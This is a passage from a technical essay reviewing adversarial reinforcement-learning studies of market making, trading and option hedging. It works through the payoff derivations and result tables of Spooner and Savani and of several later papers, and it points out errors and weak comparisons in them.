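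In 1,000 simulated sessions, this strategy earned 65.0 on average with a standard deviation of 6.6. A strategy with the same average spread, always centred on the mid-price, earned 68.4 with a standard deviation of 12.7. Adjusting the quotes to the inventory thus cost 5% of the profit and roughly halved its variability, for a Sharpe ratio of 9.8 instead of 5.4. (The formulas are approximations. Guéant, Lehalle and Fernandez-Tapia, in *Dealing with the Inventory Risk. A solution to the market making problem* (2011), call it an open problem whether the original quotes are even admissible, and prove a result for a version with inventory limits.)

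The formulas also assume that the market maker knows $k$ and $\sigma$ and that the price has no trend. Spooner and Savani wanted a market maker that would still do well if such assumptions were wrong.

### The adversary's controls

In their game, the market maker chooses the distances of its two quotes from the mid-price at every step. The adversary chooses three parameters within fixed ranges:

| Parameter | Adversary's range | Avellaneda and Stoikov's value |
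|---|---|---|
| Price drift $b$ | −5 to 5 | 0 |
| Order arrival $A$ | 105 to 175 | 140 |
| Book depth $k$ | 1.125 to 1.875 | 1.5 |

Volatility stays at 2. The game is zero-sum, and the market maker's payoff in each step is the expected change in the value of its cash and shares. The market maker must quote at every step, a rule that *Robust Market Making* (2025) later relaxed.

The drift $b$ is a rate per session. In one step it moves the price by $0.005b$, at most 2.5 cents, while the random part of the move has a standard deviation of 14 cents. The adversary's push is therefore hard to notice in any single step, but it can add up to $5 over a session.

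Both agents observe the time and the market maker's inventory, although other traders in a real market rarely know that inventory. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Trading and Reinforcement Learning*, Spooner (2021) defends this choice by assuming that the market is efficient enough for traders to infer the inventory from the market maker's trades.

### Solving one step

Let $d = 0.005b$ be the drift in one step, $H$ the inventory at the start of the step, and $p_{\text{bid}}$ and $p_{\text{ask}}$ the probabilities that each quote fills. The market maker's expected payoff is

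$$f = p_{\text{bid}}\,(\delta_{\text{bid}} + d) + p_{\text{ask}}\,(\delta_{\text{ask}} - d) + dH.$$

If the market maker buys, it pays $\delta_{\text{bid}}$ less than the mid-price and then gains the drift on the new share. If it sells, it receives $\delta_{\text{ask}}$ more than the mid-price and gives up the drift on the share it sold. The last term is the drift on the shares it already holds.

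The adversary wants $f$ to be low. Collecting the terms in $d$ gives

$$d\,\big(H + p_{\text{bid}} - p_{\text{ask}}\big),$$

and the bracket is the expected inventory after the step. Since $H$ is a whole number and the two probabilities differ by less than 1, the bracket has the same sign as $H$ unless $H$ is zero. If the market maker holds shares, the adversary therefore pushes the price down as hard as it can. If the market maker is short (it has sold shares it will have to buy back), the adversary pushes the price up.

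For the market maker, the bid affects only the first term, which is proportional to $e^{-k\delta_{\text{bid}}}(\delta_{\text{bid}}+d)$. Its derivative is zero when $1 - k(\delta_{\text{bid}}+d) = 0$, and the ask works the same way with the sign of $d$ reversed. So the best quotes are

$$\delta_{\text{bid}} = \frac1k - d, \qquad \delta_{\text{ask}} = \frac1k + d.$$

Suppose the mid-price is 100, the market maker holds 4 shares, and $A$ and $k$ have Avellaneda and Stoikov's values. The adversary sets $b = -5$, so $d = -0.025$. The market maker's optimal bid is 99.308, which is 0.692 below the mid-price, and its optimal ask is 100.642, which is 0.642 above. The bid fills with probability 24.8% and the ask with probability 26.7%. The market maker expects to earn 0.344 from trading and lose 0.100 on its four shares, for a net gain of 0.244.

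The paper reverses these signs. Its payoff has the same form as the one above, but its solution gives $1/k + b$ for the bid and $1/k - b$ for the ask. The error starts in the first derivative, though the second derivatives agree with the payoff. Spooner's thesis gets the correct result by keeping the formula and swapping the labels of the two quotes. In the example, the reversed quotes would cost only about 0.001 per step, but the market maker would buy more often than it sells while the price is falling.

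The printed formulas also use $b$ where they should use the drift per step. If used as written, they put the best ask 4.33 below the mid-price when the drift is −5, so the market maker would lose money by selling there.

Under Spooner and Savani's payoff, when the market maker's inventory is zero, the only equilibrium drift is zero. If the drift is upwards, the market maker's best quotes make buying more likely than selling, so its expected inventory is positive and the adversary would do better to push the price down. The reverse is true of a downward drift. Spooner and Savani state instead that every drift is part of some equilibrium when the inventory is zero.

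If the adversary also controls $A$ and $k$, it picks the lowest arrival rate and the highest $k$, because both make fills less likely. Spooner proves this case in the thesis. His proof treats a push as harmful to both quotes, although a falling price makes a sale more profitable. The conclusion still holds with pushes of at most 2.5 cents. With no drift, these choices of $A$ and $k$ reduce the market maker's expected trading profit from 0.34 to 0.21 per step.

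### Where the caution comes from

Shifting the quotes by 2.5 cents would offer little protection. The incentives are much stronger in the full game, because a share bought now loses 2.5 cents at every step while the market maker remains long.

With two steps left and four shares in hand, another share will lose 5 cents by the end, so the best bid is 0.717 below the mid-price instead of 0.692. With ten steps left and 12 shares, the shift is 25 cents. The bid is then 0.917 below the mid-price and fills 18% of the time, while the ask is 0.417 above it and fills 37% of the time. This closely resembles the behaviour of Avellaneda and Stoikov's risk-averse market maker, whose quotes also shift further when more of the session remains, although the market maker here maximizes only its average return.

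The two-step example shows that repeating the one-step quotes at every step does not give an equilibrium of the whole game, although Spooner's thesis claims that it does. The adversary's part of the one-step solution still holds in the longer game. In this model the quotes move with the mid-price, and the chance of a fill depends only on their distance from it. A push therefore changes the value of the current inventory but nothing that happens later, so the adversary can choose each push separately.

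An adversary that always pushes against the inventory $H$ has nearly the same effect on the average return as a fee of 2.5 cents per share per step. A designer could add such a fee to the reward without training a second agent. Market-making research has long used penalties of this kind. Spooner and Savani tested two, $\zeta H^2$ at every step and $\eta H^2$ at the end of the session. At $\zeta = 0.01$, the per-step penalty equals the loss from the adversary's push when the market maker holds 2.5 shares. The penalty is greater than that loss for larger inventories and less for smaller ones.

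### Training

Spooner and Savani adapted RARL so that both agents learn at the same time instead of in turns. Each agent uses an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of its value. The market maker draws its spread and the centre of its quotes from normal distributions whose parameters are cubic polynomials of time and inventory. The adversary draws the parameters it controls from distributions that cover exactly the permitted ranges. Training took a million episodes, each starting at a random time with an inventory between −50 and 50.

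The market makers trained against three adversaries. The "fixed" adversary always uses Avellaneda and Stoikov's values for $b$, $A$ and $k$, so training against it is ordinary reinforcement learning. The "random" adversary draws the three values at the start of each episode and keeps them until the end, which is domain randomisation. The "strategic" adversary learns which values to choose and can change them at every step.

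Early in training against the strategic adversary, each agent kept adapting to the other. According to Spooner, the market maker at first ignored its inventory and skewed its quotes towards either buying or selling. When the adversary chose an upward drift, for example, the market maker accumulated shares to profit from the rise. The quotes swung back and forth until about episode 75,000, when the market maker began to skew them to bring its inventory back towards zero. A drift in either direction then did it little harm. This strategy resembles the low stance that protects a robot from pushes on both sides, and here the market maker learned it without a population of adversaries.

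### Results in the fixed market

The table gives results for market makers trained without an inventory penalty. Spooner and Savani tested each over 100,000 episodes in the fixed market. This test is grade 2 for most of the agents, because the fixed values lie exactly in the middle of the adversary's ranges. The agent trained in the fixed market was tested in the same market it trained in.

| Training opponent | Profit | Sharpe ratio | Final inventory (standard deviation) | Average spread |
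|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 67.0 ± 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 | 1.42 |
| Random | 66.7 ± 11.8 | 5.65 | 7.14 | 1.36 |
| Strategic, drift only | 65.5 ± 6.9 | 9.51 | 2.14 | 1.43 |
| Strategic, $A$ only | 66.9 ± 13.1 | 5.11 | 7.76 | 1.46 |
| Strategic, $k$ only | 66.9 ± 12.7 | 5.27 | 7.92 | 1.45 |
| Strategic, all three | 65.1 ± 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 | 1.44 |

(The paper defines the Sharpe ratio as the mean divided by the variance, but the numbers in its tables are the mean divided by the standard deviation.)

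Training against the drift adversary reduced the average profit by 2% and its standard deviation by 42%, which is a very good tradeoff for most market makers. The spread hardly changed, so their customers would pay about the same to trade.

The two agents trained with fixed or random parameters had no reason to limit their inventory. In the fixed market the price has no trend, so holding shares costs nothing on average. In the random market the price can trend strongly, but upward and downward drifts are equally likely and the market maker can't observe which it has. Its gains and losses on inventory cancel on average, so an agent that maximises its average return ignores them. The strategic adversary chooses from the same range of drifts, but it sees the inventory and always picks the harmful direction, so holding inventory loses money on average.

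Control over $A$ or $k$ alone doesn't have this effect. Spooner and Savani explain that such an adversary almost always makes fills as rare as it can, which lowers the profit whatever the market maker holds. The best one-step quotes don't depend on $A$, so the market maker can learn almost nothing from an adversary that controls only $A$. Rarer fills make unwanted shares harder to sell, but holding them loses no money on average when the price has no trend.

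An adversary that controls only $k$ should at least change the spread. When $k$ is at its highest, the best one-step spread is 1.07, compared with 1.33 in the fixed market. Yet the agent trained against that adversary quoted a wider spread, 1.45. Perhaps the adversary didn't stay at its most harmful value, or the market maker hadn't finished adapting.

Spooner and Savani let the adversary control $A$ and $k$ as well as the drift because the combination allows more elaborate attacks. For example, the adversary might let the market maker build up a large inventory and then move the price against it, as in a pump-and-dump scheme. Giving the adversary this extra control during training raised the market maker's Sharpe ratio from 9.51 to 9.78. With 100,000 test episodes, sampling noise is only about 0.02. But Spooner and Savani don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the gain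 of 0.27 could be due to chance.

### The same caution from a penalty

A plain inventory penalty achieves much the same effect as the adversary, as expected if the adversary works mainly by making inventory expensive to hold. The table shows Sharpe ratios in the fixed market for different values of $\zeta$, the inventory penalty applied at every step. The strategic adversary here controls all three parameters.

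| Penalty $\zeta$ | Fixed training | Random training | Strategic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.57 | 5.65 | 9.78 |
| 0.001 | 8.94 | 9.11 | 9.85 |
| 0.01 | 9.36 | 9.54 | 9.43 |

With a penalty of 0.01, the Sharpe ratio is 9.36 without an adversary and 9.54 with random training. Most of the increase from 5.57 to 9.78 therefore comes from discouraging inventory, however this is done. Avellaneda and Stoikov's formula, which needs no training but assumes the right parameters, had already reached about 9.8 with the same settings.

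Training against the adversary still has a small advantage over the penalties that Spooner and Savani tried. The market maker trained this way earned 65.1 with a spread of 1.44 and a standard deviation of 6.7. The agent with a penalty of 0.01 and fixed training had almost the same standard deviation, but it earned 63.4 with a spread of 1.60. At a penalty of 0.001, the spread was also 1.44 and the profit was slightly higher, at 66.1, but the standard deviation rose to 7.4. A penalty between the two might close the gap, but the paper doesn't test one. The terminal penalty did worse. Its best Sharpe ratio without a strategic adversary was 7.79.

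A designer who uses an adversary instead of a tuned penalty still has to choose the range of the drift, and that range determines how expensive inventory is. Spooner writes that he set the width of the ranges by experiment. If he had allowed drifts of up to 1 instead of 5, each share would have cost half a cent per step, and the market maker would presumably have held more shares.

Combining adversarial training with an inventory penalty helped only slightly. The best Sharpe ratio in the paper, 9.85, comes from strategic training with the small penalty, and every other penalty lowered the adversarially trained market maker's Sharpe ratio. Spooner and Savani suspect that an inventory penalty gives the adversary more power and can make the market maker avoid trading.

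Spooner and Savani also say that strategic training beat the other two kinds under every penalty, and in a short conference summary they describe a strict ordering with strategic training first and fixed training last. But in their table, random training scored higher than strategic training at $\zeta = 0.01$, with 9.54 against 9.43.

### Different numbers in the thesis

Spooner's thesis reports the fixed-market results again, but with different profits. The market maker trained in a fixed market earns 49.9 ± 15.3, with a Sharpe ratio of 3.26, and the one trained against an adversary with all three controls earns 61.6 ± 6.6, with a ratio of 9.30. In these results, training against the adversary both raises the average profit and makes it less variable. The inventories and spreads are almost identical to those in the paper, so these are probably the same agents with profit measured differently.

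Calculating expected earnings from the model can help decide between the two versions. If a market maker keeps its quotes centred with a spread of 1.42, each quote is filled in 24% of steps and earns 0.71 per fill. The total over 200 steps is about 68.5, close to the paper's 67.0. To earn only 49.9 with the same spread, the market maker would have to keep its quotes far off-centre for much of the session.

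The adversary outperforms a penalty in both versions. In the thesis, the adversary reaches a ratio of 9.30, while a penalty of 0.01 reaches 9.02 with fixed training and 9.15 with random training. An adversary that controls only $A$ or only $k$ again does not help, with ratios of 2.80 and 3.02.

### Other test markets

A better test of robustness would change the market. Spooner and Savani ran such tests in the random and strategic markets, but they describe the results mostly in words and give figures only for the random market. There, agents from fixed training earned as much on average as before, but the variance of their profit rose by 98.1%, averaged over the different penalties. For agents from random training, it rose by 86.0%.

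Spooner concludes that such changes would halve the Sharpe ratio. This is true if the ratio's denominator is the variance. If it is the standard deviation, as in the tables, the ratio falls by about 29% after fixed training and 27% after random training, so random training hardly helped.

The paper states that the strategically trained market makers also had higher profits and Sharpe ratios than the others in the random and strategic markets. This is plausible, since an agent that holds few shares loses little when the price trends. But the paper gives no numbers, so readers can't tell how large the advantage was or whether an agent with an inventory penalty would have done just as well. That agent is the important comparison because it also holds few shares.

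None of these tests goes beyond grade 2 for the strategically trained agents. The random market draws its parameters from the same ranges the adversary used, and the strategic market is grade 1 if the opponent is the one from training. Spooner and Savani didn't test higher volatility, stronger drift or real prices. They chose a mathematical model to study adversarial training without the biases of historical data.

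### The equilibrium check

RARL is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, so Spooner and Savani checked the result by freezing one agent's policy and training the other to find its best response. Neither agent moved away from its existing policy, which they take as a sign that the pair is close to a Nash equilibrium.

But if each agent continued from its trained policy, it may have stayed at a local optimum. The market maker's policy is also limited to cubic polynomials, so it might be unable to represent a better response. The paper doesn't report how much either agent could gain.

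For the adversary that controls only drift, theory fills much of this gap. Its best response to any market maker that holds shares is to choose the most negative drift allowed. The learned adversary does almost exactly that, switching rapidly from one extreme to the other as the inventory passes through zero. The market maker's best strategy is less certain, because its quotes should depend on the time left as well as the inventory, and the one-step solution that Spooner and Savani use for comparison leaves out time.

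## Adversaries in richer market models and real price data

Spooner and Savani's adversary controlled three parameters of a market in which orders arrive independently and trades never move the price. Studies from 2025 and 2026 let an adversary change other features, such as the clustering of orders, the state of the economy or the price path. Two also test the protagonist on real prices from later years.

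### Orders that attract more orders

Real orders tend to arrive in bursts. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, from September 2026, models this with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. On each side of the market, the arrival rate $\lambda$ follows

$$\lambda_{n+1} = \lambda_n + \kappa_H\,(A-\lambda_n)\,\Delta t + \gamma_H\,\Delta N_n.$$

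Here $\Delta N_n$ is 1 if the market maker has just traded on that side and 0 otherwise, $\gamma_H$ is the jump after a trade, and $\kappa_H$ is the speed at which the rate returns to its normal level $A$. With $A = 140$, $\kappa_H = 60$, $\gamma_H = 20$ and 200 steps per session, one trade raises the rate from 140 to 160. If no more trades follow, the rate falls to 154, then 150, and so on towards 140.

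Trades also move the mid-price, which falls by $\xi$ after the market maker buys and rises by $\xi$ after it sells. Either trade costs the market maker $\xi$ on the share traded, so with no inventory it should quote $\xi$ further from the mid-price on both sides.

The printed payoff formula omits the effect of the price change on shares the market maker already holds. If it holds four shares and $\xi$ is 0.5, a purchase lowers their value by another 2.00 and a sale raises it by 2.00. Either change is about three times what a typical quote earns, so price impact alone is a strong reason to sell off inventory. The omission affects only the theory, because the simulator moves the price after every trade.

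At the start of each episode, the adversary chooses six parameters that stay fixed until the episode ends: the drift, $A$, the book depth $k$, $\kappa_H$, $\gamma_H$ and $\xi$. Spooner and Savani's adversary could change the drift at every step to move prices against the market maker's inventory. The new study's version of their method also fixes one drift per episode, so its adversary is weaker than the original.

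The study compares four market makers. The first trained in the fixed standard market, the second with all six parameters drawn at random, the third against an adversary that controls only the drift, $A$ and $k$, and the fourth against an adversary that controls all six parameters. Each observes only its own inventory and the time, over the latest 40 steps. The fourth uses an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order, while the others use a plain network.

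The tests cover 19 markets, all inside the random agent's training ranges. The markets are grade 2 for that agent and for the six-control agent. For the three-control agent, 12 of them are grade 4, because they contain clustering or price impact that its adversary couldn't create. The table shows the average profit in the worst 10% of sessions (the 10% CVaR), averaged across markets with the same drift direction.

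| Training | Rising price (6 markets) | No trend (8) | Falling price (5) | Worst of the 19 | Final inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −1.8 | 4.3 | 12.0 | −5.1 | −1.3 |
| Random | 2.8 | 9.9 | 20.2 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Three-control adversary | 7.0 | 9.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Six-control adversary, LSTM | 15.2 | 16.5 | 22.4 | 7.1 | −0.15 |

The paper reports that training against the three-control adversary beat random training in only 9 of the 19 markets. The random agent tended to end sessions about 1.5 shares short, and a short position gains when the price falls. This is a simpler explanation for where adversarial training did worse, and it fits the results better than the paper's own, which is clustered orders, frequent trading during strong drifts and a lack of variety in training. Adversarial training won in all six rising markets, and random training won in all five falling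 ones. The random agent's average profit was 20.9 in the standard market, 15.3 with a strong upward drift and 27.3 with a strong downward drift.

Counting markets is also an odd way to judge a method designed for the worst case. In the least favourable of the 19 markets, the three-control agent scored 1.0 and the random agent scored −1.8, so the adversary improved the worst case.

The six-control agent beat the three-control agent in every market and the random agent in 18. But no agent combined an LSTM with the older adversary or with random parameters, so the improvement could come from the LSTM rather than the adversary. Clustering tends to help a market maker because it brings more orders. Switching it on in the standard market raised the six-control agent's average profit from 27.0 to 39.2. An adversary trained to reduce profits may therefore learn to leave clustering off, but the paper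 doesn't report what its adversary chose.

All four agents may have been undertrained. In the standard market, the agent trained there earned 15.0, while Avellaneda and Stoikov's formula earned 65.0 with the same parameters. Training lasted 800,000 steps, or 4,000 sessions if each session's steps count separately, whereas Spooner and Savani used a million episodes. The LSTM may mainly have helped the agent learn faster. The results average five random seeds, but the published variation is between sessions, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

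The study also checks whether the six-control agent profits by betting on the price direction. It compares average final inventories with a bootstrap, which resamples the results many times, and gets p-values of 0.504 against the random agent and 0.501 against the three-control agent. These values are suspicious because the calculation would give about 0.5 for any data if it counts how often a resampled difference exceeds the observed one. The six-control agent's average final inventory is the closest to zero, which is more reassuring, but its inventory varies more between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 1.05 compared with roughly 0.75 for the others.

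### The option not to quote

Real market makers can sometimes stay out of the market. The London Stock Exchange, for example, requires registered market makers to quote for only 90% of the mandatory trading period. *Robust Market Making*, a 2023 conference paper that went online in August 2025, tests whether having the option to stop quoting helps a market maker.

Training has three stages. First, an adversary with Spooner and Savani's three controls trains and is then frozen. Second, a market maker that always quotes trains against it. Third, another network learns when to use that market maker's quotes. One version of this network can quote on both sides or not at all, and another can also quote on one side only. All of them see the time and the inventory. The test uses the standard fixed market, which makes it grade 2 for agents trained against an adversary.

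| Training opponent | Profit, always quoting | Sharpe ratio, always quoting | Sharpe ratio, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 66.8 ± 11.3 | 5.93 | 6.07 |
| Random | 61.0 ± 4.1 | 14.79 | 14.84 |
| Adversary, drift only | 61.1 ± 4.1 | 15.01 | 15.04 |
| Adversary, $A$ only | 54.6 ± 4.1 | 13.35 | 13.39 |
| Adversary, $k$ only | 54.6 ± 4.1 | 13.39 | 13.52 |
| Adversary, all three | 57.7 ± 3.5 | 16.54 | 16.64 |

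The option to stay out made almost no difference. With four options and the full adversary, the agent still quoted on both sides 99.6% of the time, and the lowest figure in any setting was 96.3%. One reason is that the market maker could already do nearly the same thing by placing a quote 3.00 from the mid-price, where it fills less than 1% of the time.

The comparison between opponents is harder to believe. An adversary that controlled only $A$ didn't improve the Sharpe ratio in the 2020 study, but here it more than doubles the ratio, and so does random training. The fixed-market agent may have had a bad training run, but the paper doesn't report the spread between runs.

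The standard deviations also look too small. With quotes 75 cents from the mid-price, the random timing of orders should make the profit vary by about 6 per session even without price risk. The reported 3.5 to 4.1 may measure something else, or the simulator may execute trades differently.

As in the 2020 study, a small inventory penalty achieved much of the adversary's effect. With a penalty of 0.001 per step, the agent trained in the fixed market earned 64.6 ± 4.4, with a Sharpe ratio of 14.56. The agent trained against the full adversary without a penalty had a higher Sharpe ratio, 16.54, but a lower profit, 57.7.

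### Rival market makers

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) first trains an adversary that sets the order arrival rate and volatility based on the price and time. The adversary earns a reward when a fixed quoting rule does badly. A learning market maker then trains in the adversary's market, where it sees the price, the time, and its own inventory and cash.

A's profit was 506 ± 36 in the fixed market (grade 2) and 626 ± 40 in the adversary's market (grade 1), so the adversary had made the market 24% more profitable. Both profits are averages of the running profit over the session, so the final profits are about twice as high.

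The drop in the number of steps without a trade, from 27.0 to 16.9, suggests why. If a session has 200 steps, which fits the fixed market's figure of 27.0, the adversary must have raised the arrival rate from 400 to about 495, also an increase of 24% and close to its limit of 500. The extra orders probably filled the fixed quoting rule's inventory and triggered its inventory penalties. For A, they just brought more business, so A can't have learned much about surviving hard conditions.

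The Sharpe ratios don't help either. The paper calculates them by dividing the average of the running profit over the session by its standard deviation. If profit grows in a straight line from zero, this ratio is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, however fast it grows. Every ratio in the paper is between 1.64 and 1.86.

The study then trains rivals alongside the already trained A. B1 learns to maximise its own profit, and B2 learns to minimise A's. All the tests below use the fixed market.

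| Pairing | Profit of the first agent | Profit of the second agent | First agent's share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B1 | 193 ± 20 | 275 ± 19 | 37% |
| A with B2 | 81 ± 12 | 261 ± 22 | 16% |
| B1 with B2 | 105 ± 11 | 234 ± 22 | 24% |

A earned 84% less against B2 than it had alone. The simulator divides orders by how attractive each quote is relative to the others, so a market maker without competitors gets almost every order even at poor prices. A had learned to quote about 2.48 from the mid-price. When B2 quoted 1.48, A barely changed its quote, to 2.52, because it can't observe its rivals.

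Competition is a grade 4 change for A. The adversary could vary orders and volatility but never undercut A's quotes. The study has no version of A trained without the adversary, so it can't show whether adversarial training made the loss larger or smaller. B1, which had trained with a competitor but never with the adversary, lost 76% against B2.

### An economy the trader can't observe

Instead of setting volatility directly, an adversary can change the economic conditions that affect prices. In the January 2026 study by Xia and colleagues, a neural network generates artificial prices and trading volumes from earlier market data and 46 US economic indicators, such as interest rates. This generator trains with a second network that tries to distinguish its output from real data, an arrangement known as a generative adversarial network. That second network only judges realism. The trader's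 adversary is a separate agent that alters the indicators fed into the finished generator:

$$M^* = M + \epsilon M^{\alpha},$$

where $M$ contains the published indicators, $M^{\alpha}$ is the adversary's change and $\epsilon$ limits its size.

Once a day, the trader chooses whether to own a fund, bet against it or hold no position. It sees its own previous action and technical indicators computed from recent prices, but not the adversary's change.

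This is a Bayesian game, in which players lack some relevant information and act on beliefs that they update by Bayes' rule. Suppose the adversary is equally likely to have left interest rates alone or raised them. The fund falls by more than 1% on 10% of normal days and on 30% of days after an increase. When the trader sees such a fall, the probability of an increase rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.3}{0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 75\%.$$

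If owning the fund earns 3 in normal conditions and loses 2 after an increase, the expected result drops from 0.50 to −0.75, so the trader should sell. Xia and colleagues aim for an equilibrium in which the trader follows the best policy given its beliefs and the adversary makes the most damaging changes.

In the working system, the trader's belief is a range of quantiles predicted by an LSTM, whose training target is a five-day moving average of returns. This belief is less exact, and is closer to a forecast of recent market conditions than to a probability for each possible change in the economy.

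The two agents train by fictitious self-play, in which each learns against the average of its opponent's past policies rather than the latest one. In the game of one-cent price moves, these averages approach the equilibrium, although alternating best replies never do. Convergence is not guaranteed with neural networks, but averaging should still make the opponent change more slowly.

### Nine funds from 2021 to 2024

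Xia and colleagues tested the trader on real prices of nine exchange-traded funds that hold stocks, commodities or currencies. They trained on each fund's history up to 2017, validated on 2018–2020 and tested on 2021–2024, which is grade 5. The table averages their published results over the nine funds. Maximum drawdown is the largest loss from a peak.

| Method | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
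|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | −0.2% | 0.10 | 35.7% |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | 9.7% | 0.97 | 25.5% |
| Belief network and self-play, no generator | 10.4% | 0.99 | 23.2% |
| The same, with an adversary that alters the trader's observations | 8.9% | 0.89 | 20.6% |
| Generator with random changes, no adversary | 12.0% | 1.16 | 23.3% |
| Generator and adversary, no self-play | 9.1% | 0.98 | 25.2% |
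| Full method | 16.5% | 1.44 | 17.8% |

The full method beat the version with random changes on all three measures for every fund. The adversary helped only when combined with both the generator and self-play. When it altered the trader's observations directly, without the generator, the average return and Sharpe ratio fell. On the gold fund, the return dropped from 9.25% to 1.37% a year, while the drawdown shrank from 11.1% to 2.8%, mostly because the trader did so little. When an ordinary policy-gradient method replaced self-play, training with the generator and the adversary gave worse average results than random changes without an adversary.

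A Wilcoxon test comparing the full method with random changes across the nine funds gives a p-value of 0.002. This is the smallest value possible with nine pairs, and it occurs only when the full method wins on every fund. But the funds aren't independent, because three hold US stocks and two others hold commodities that partly overlap. The random-changes results for the British pound fund are also identical to those of an unrelated baseline on all three measures, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

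Xia and colleagues don't report the spread between random seeds. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over four years has a standard error of about 0.5, so the average lead of 0.28 would mean little on a single fund. The lead's consistent direction is stronger evidence than its size. They present the method as robust to the COVID pandemic, but the crash of 2020 falls in their validation period, and their detailed example is a metals fund during the volatile markets of 2022.

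### Changing the price paths directly

Hedging research uses adversaries that don't learn a policy at all. Suppose a bank sells a call option, which obliges it to pay the buyer if a stock ends above an agreed price. The bank trades the stock to offset this payment. In deep hedging, a neural network sees the price history up to date $t$ and chooses how many shares $h_t$ to hold. The final profit is

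$$p_0 + \sum_t h_t\,(S_{t+1}-S_t) - \text{payment to the buyer},$$

where $p_0$ is the price of the option and $S_t$ is the stock price. Ordinary training minimises a risk measure of this profit, such as CVaR or the negative of the certainty equivalent from exponential utility, over many simulated price paths.

*Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (Schneider, Looser and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method from *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025). The method replaces the adversary agent with an optimiser that moves the training paths. A budget limits the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered collections of paths, which is roughly how far the paths have to move on average to turn one collection into the other. All collections within the budget form a Wasserstein ball.

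One attack runs as follows:

1. Run the current hedging network on every path and calculate its loss.
2. For each price on each path, calculate whether a small increase would raise or lower that loss, and by how much.
3. Move every price in the harmful direction, giving more of the budget to paths where the loss is more sensitive.
4. Update the hedging network on the altered paths, usually together with the originals.

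Suppose two paths have sensitivities of 1 and 3, and the budget $\epsilon$ limits the root mean square of the movements. The optimiser then moves prices by $0.45\epsilon$ on the first path and $1.34\epsilon$ on the second. This is the best attack to first order, meaning that the error becomes negligible relative to the budget as the budget shrinks. For larger budgets, He and colleagues repeat smaller steps and pull the paths back whenever they exceed the budget.

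A learned adversary is a policy that chooses each move without information about the future and keeps what it has learned from one round to the next. The optimiser works on a complete path, so it can change Monday's price because of what happens on Friday, and it starts again after every update of the hedger. The hedger therefore doesn't have to adapt to another learning agent. But the optimiser searches only near the existing paths, so it won't find a long sequence of harmful moves that looks nothing like them.

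Small adversarial changes can greatly increase a hedger's loss. In a simulated market with varying volatility (the Heston model), an ordinary hedger's loss rose from 1.93 to 2.47 when the adversary had a budget of 0.1, and to about 8 at a budget of 0.5. Adversarial training helped most when data was scarce. After training on 5,000 paths, hedgers had an average loss on a million new paths of 2.86 with adversarial training and 6.21 without it. The worst hedgers in these two groups had losses of 3.60 and 10.62, respectively. With 100,000 training paths, both methods produced a loss of about 1.95.

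The new paths came from the same model as the training paths, so this test is at most grade 2. The improvement comes from less overfitting to a small sample, not from robustness to a changed market. He et al. also varied the model's parameters by up to 10% and found a similar pattern. This second test is grade 2 if the altered markets stay inside the Wasserstein ball and grade 3 if they don't.

### Five stocks in March 2020

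In a grade 5 test, He and colleagues fitted a price model to five US stocks using data up to 8 March 2020, trained hedgers on simulated paths, and tested them on real prices from 9 March, during the COVID crash. They simulated the "fixed" training data with one set of estimated parameters and the "varied" data with parameters drawn from the range of 26 estimates made since 2008, following an earlier method by Lütkebohmert and colleagues. Prices start at 10, so a result of −1 is a loss of 10% of the stock's initial price.

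| Training | Apple | Amazon | Berkshire Hathaway | Google | Microsoft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −2.261 | −0.981 | −2.086 | −1.275 | −4.341 | −2.19 |
| Fixed, adversarial | −0.579 | −0.291 | −0.127 | −0.459 | −0.564 | −0.40 |
| Varied | −0.830 | −0.849 | −0.281 | 0.026 | −0.223 | −0.43 |
| Varied, adversarial | −0.739 | −0.860 | −0.294 | 0.199 | −0.144 | −0.37 |

With fixed parameters, adversarial training greatly reduced the loss on every stock. Varying the parameters without an adversary did about as well. Combining the two added little on average and gave slightly worse results on Amazon and Berkshire Hathaway.

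Each column is a single price path, and all five cover the same crash, so the table is closer to one observation than to five. It can't show how often either method would help.

### A ball around the final profit

Sebastian Jaimungal and others have developed a rival approach in which no adversary acts in the market. It places the Wasserstein ball around the distribution of the trader's final outcome rather than around the price paths. One example is David Wu and Jaimungal's 2023 paper *Robust Risk-Aware Option Hedging*, which He and colleagues cite as a method that perturbs the terminal distribution.

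This can make the worst case much easier to calculate, but whether it changes the chosen policy depends on the risk measure. Suppose a trader judges policies by the 10% CVaR of profit, and the budget allows profits to move by $\epsilon$ on average. The most harmful change lowers each of the worst 10% of profits by $10\epsilon$. Every policy's score then falls by the same $10\epsilon$, so the best policy stays the same. The ball affects the choice of policy only with other risk measures, such as those that apply a curved utility function to profits.

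Altering the price paths can change which policy is best, because a hedger that trades heavily on small price movements suffers more from altered paths than one that reacts less to them. He and colleagues didn't include Wu and Jaimungal's method in their tests.

### Old data and unlikely paths

In their October 2026 study, Schneider and colleagues add another power. Their optimiser can move paths, and it can also make some paths more likely than others. The two powers have separate budgets, $\epsilon$ for movement and $\tau$ for the change in probabilities. For small budgets and one common way of measuring the change in probabilities, the worst-case loss is approximately

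$$\text{average loss} + \epsilon \times \text{sensitivity to price changes} + \sqrt{\tau} \times \text{standard deviation of the loss}.$$

The last term links this method to the variance-seeking adversaries. Suppose two equally likely paths produce losses of 2 and 6, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. With $\tau = 0.25$, the optimiser can raise the probability of the worse path from 50% to 75%. The average loss then rises to 5, which is the original mean plus half the standard deviation. Shifting probability towards bad paths thus penalises variation in the loss across paths.

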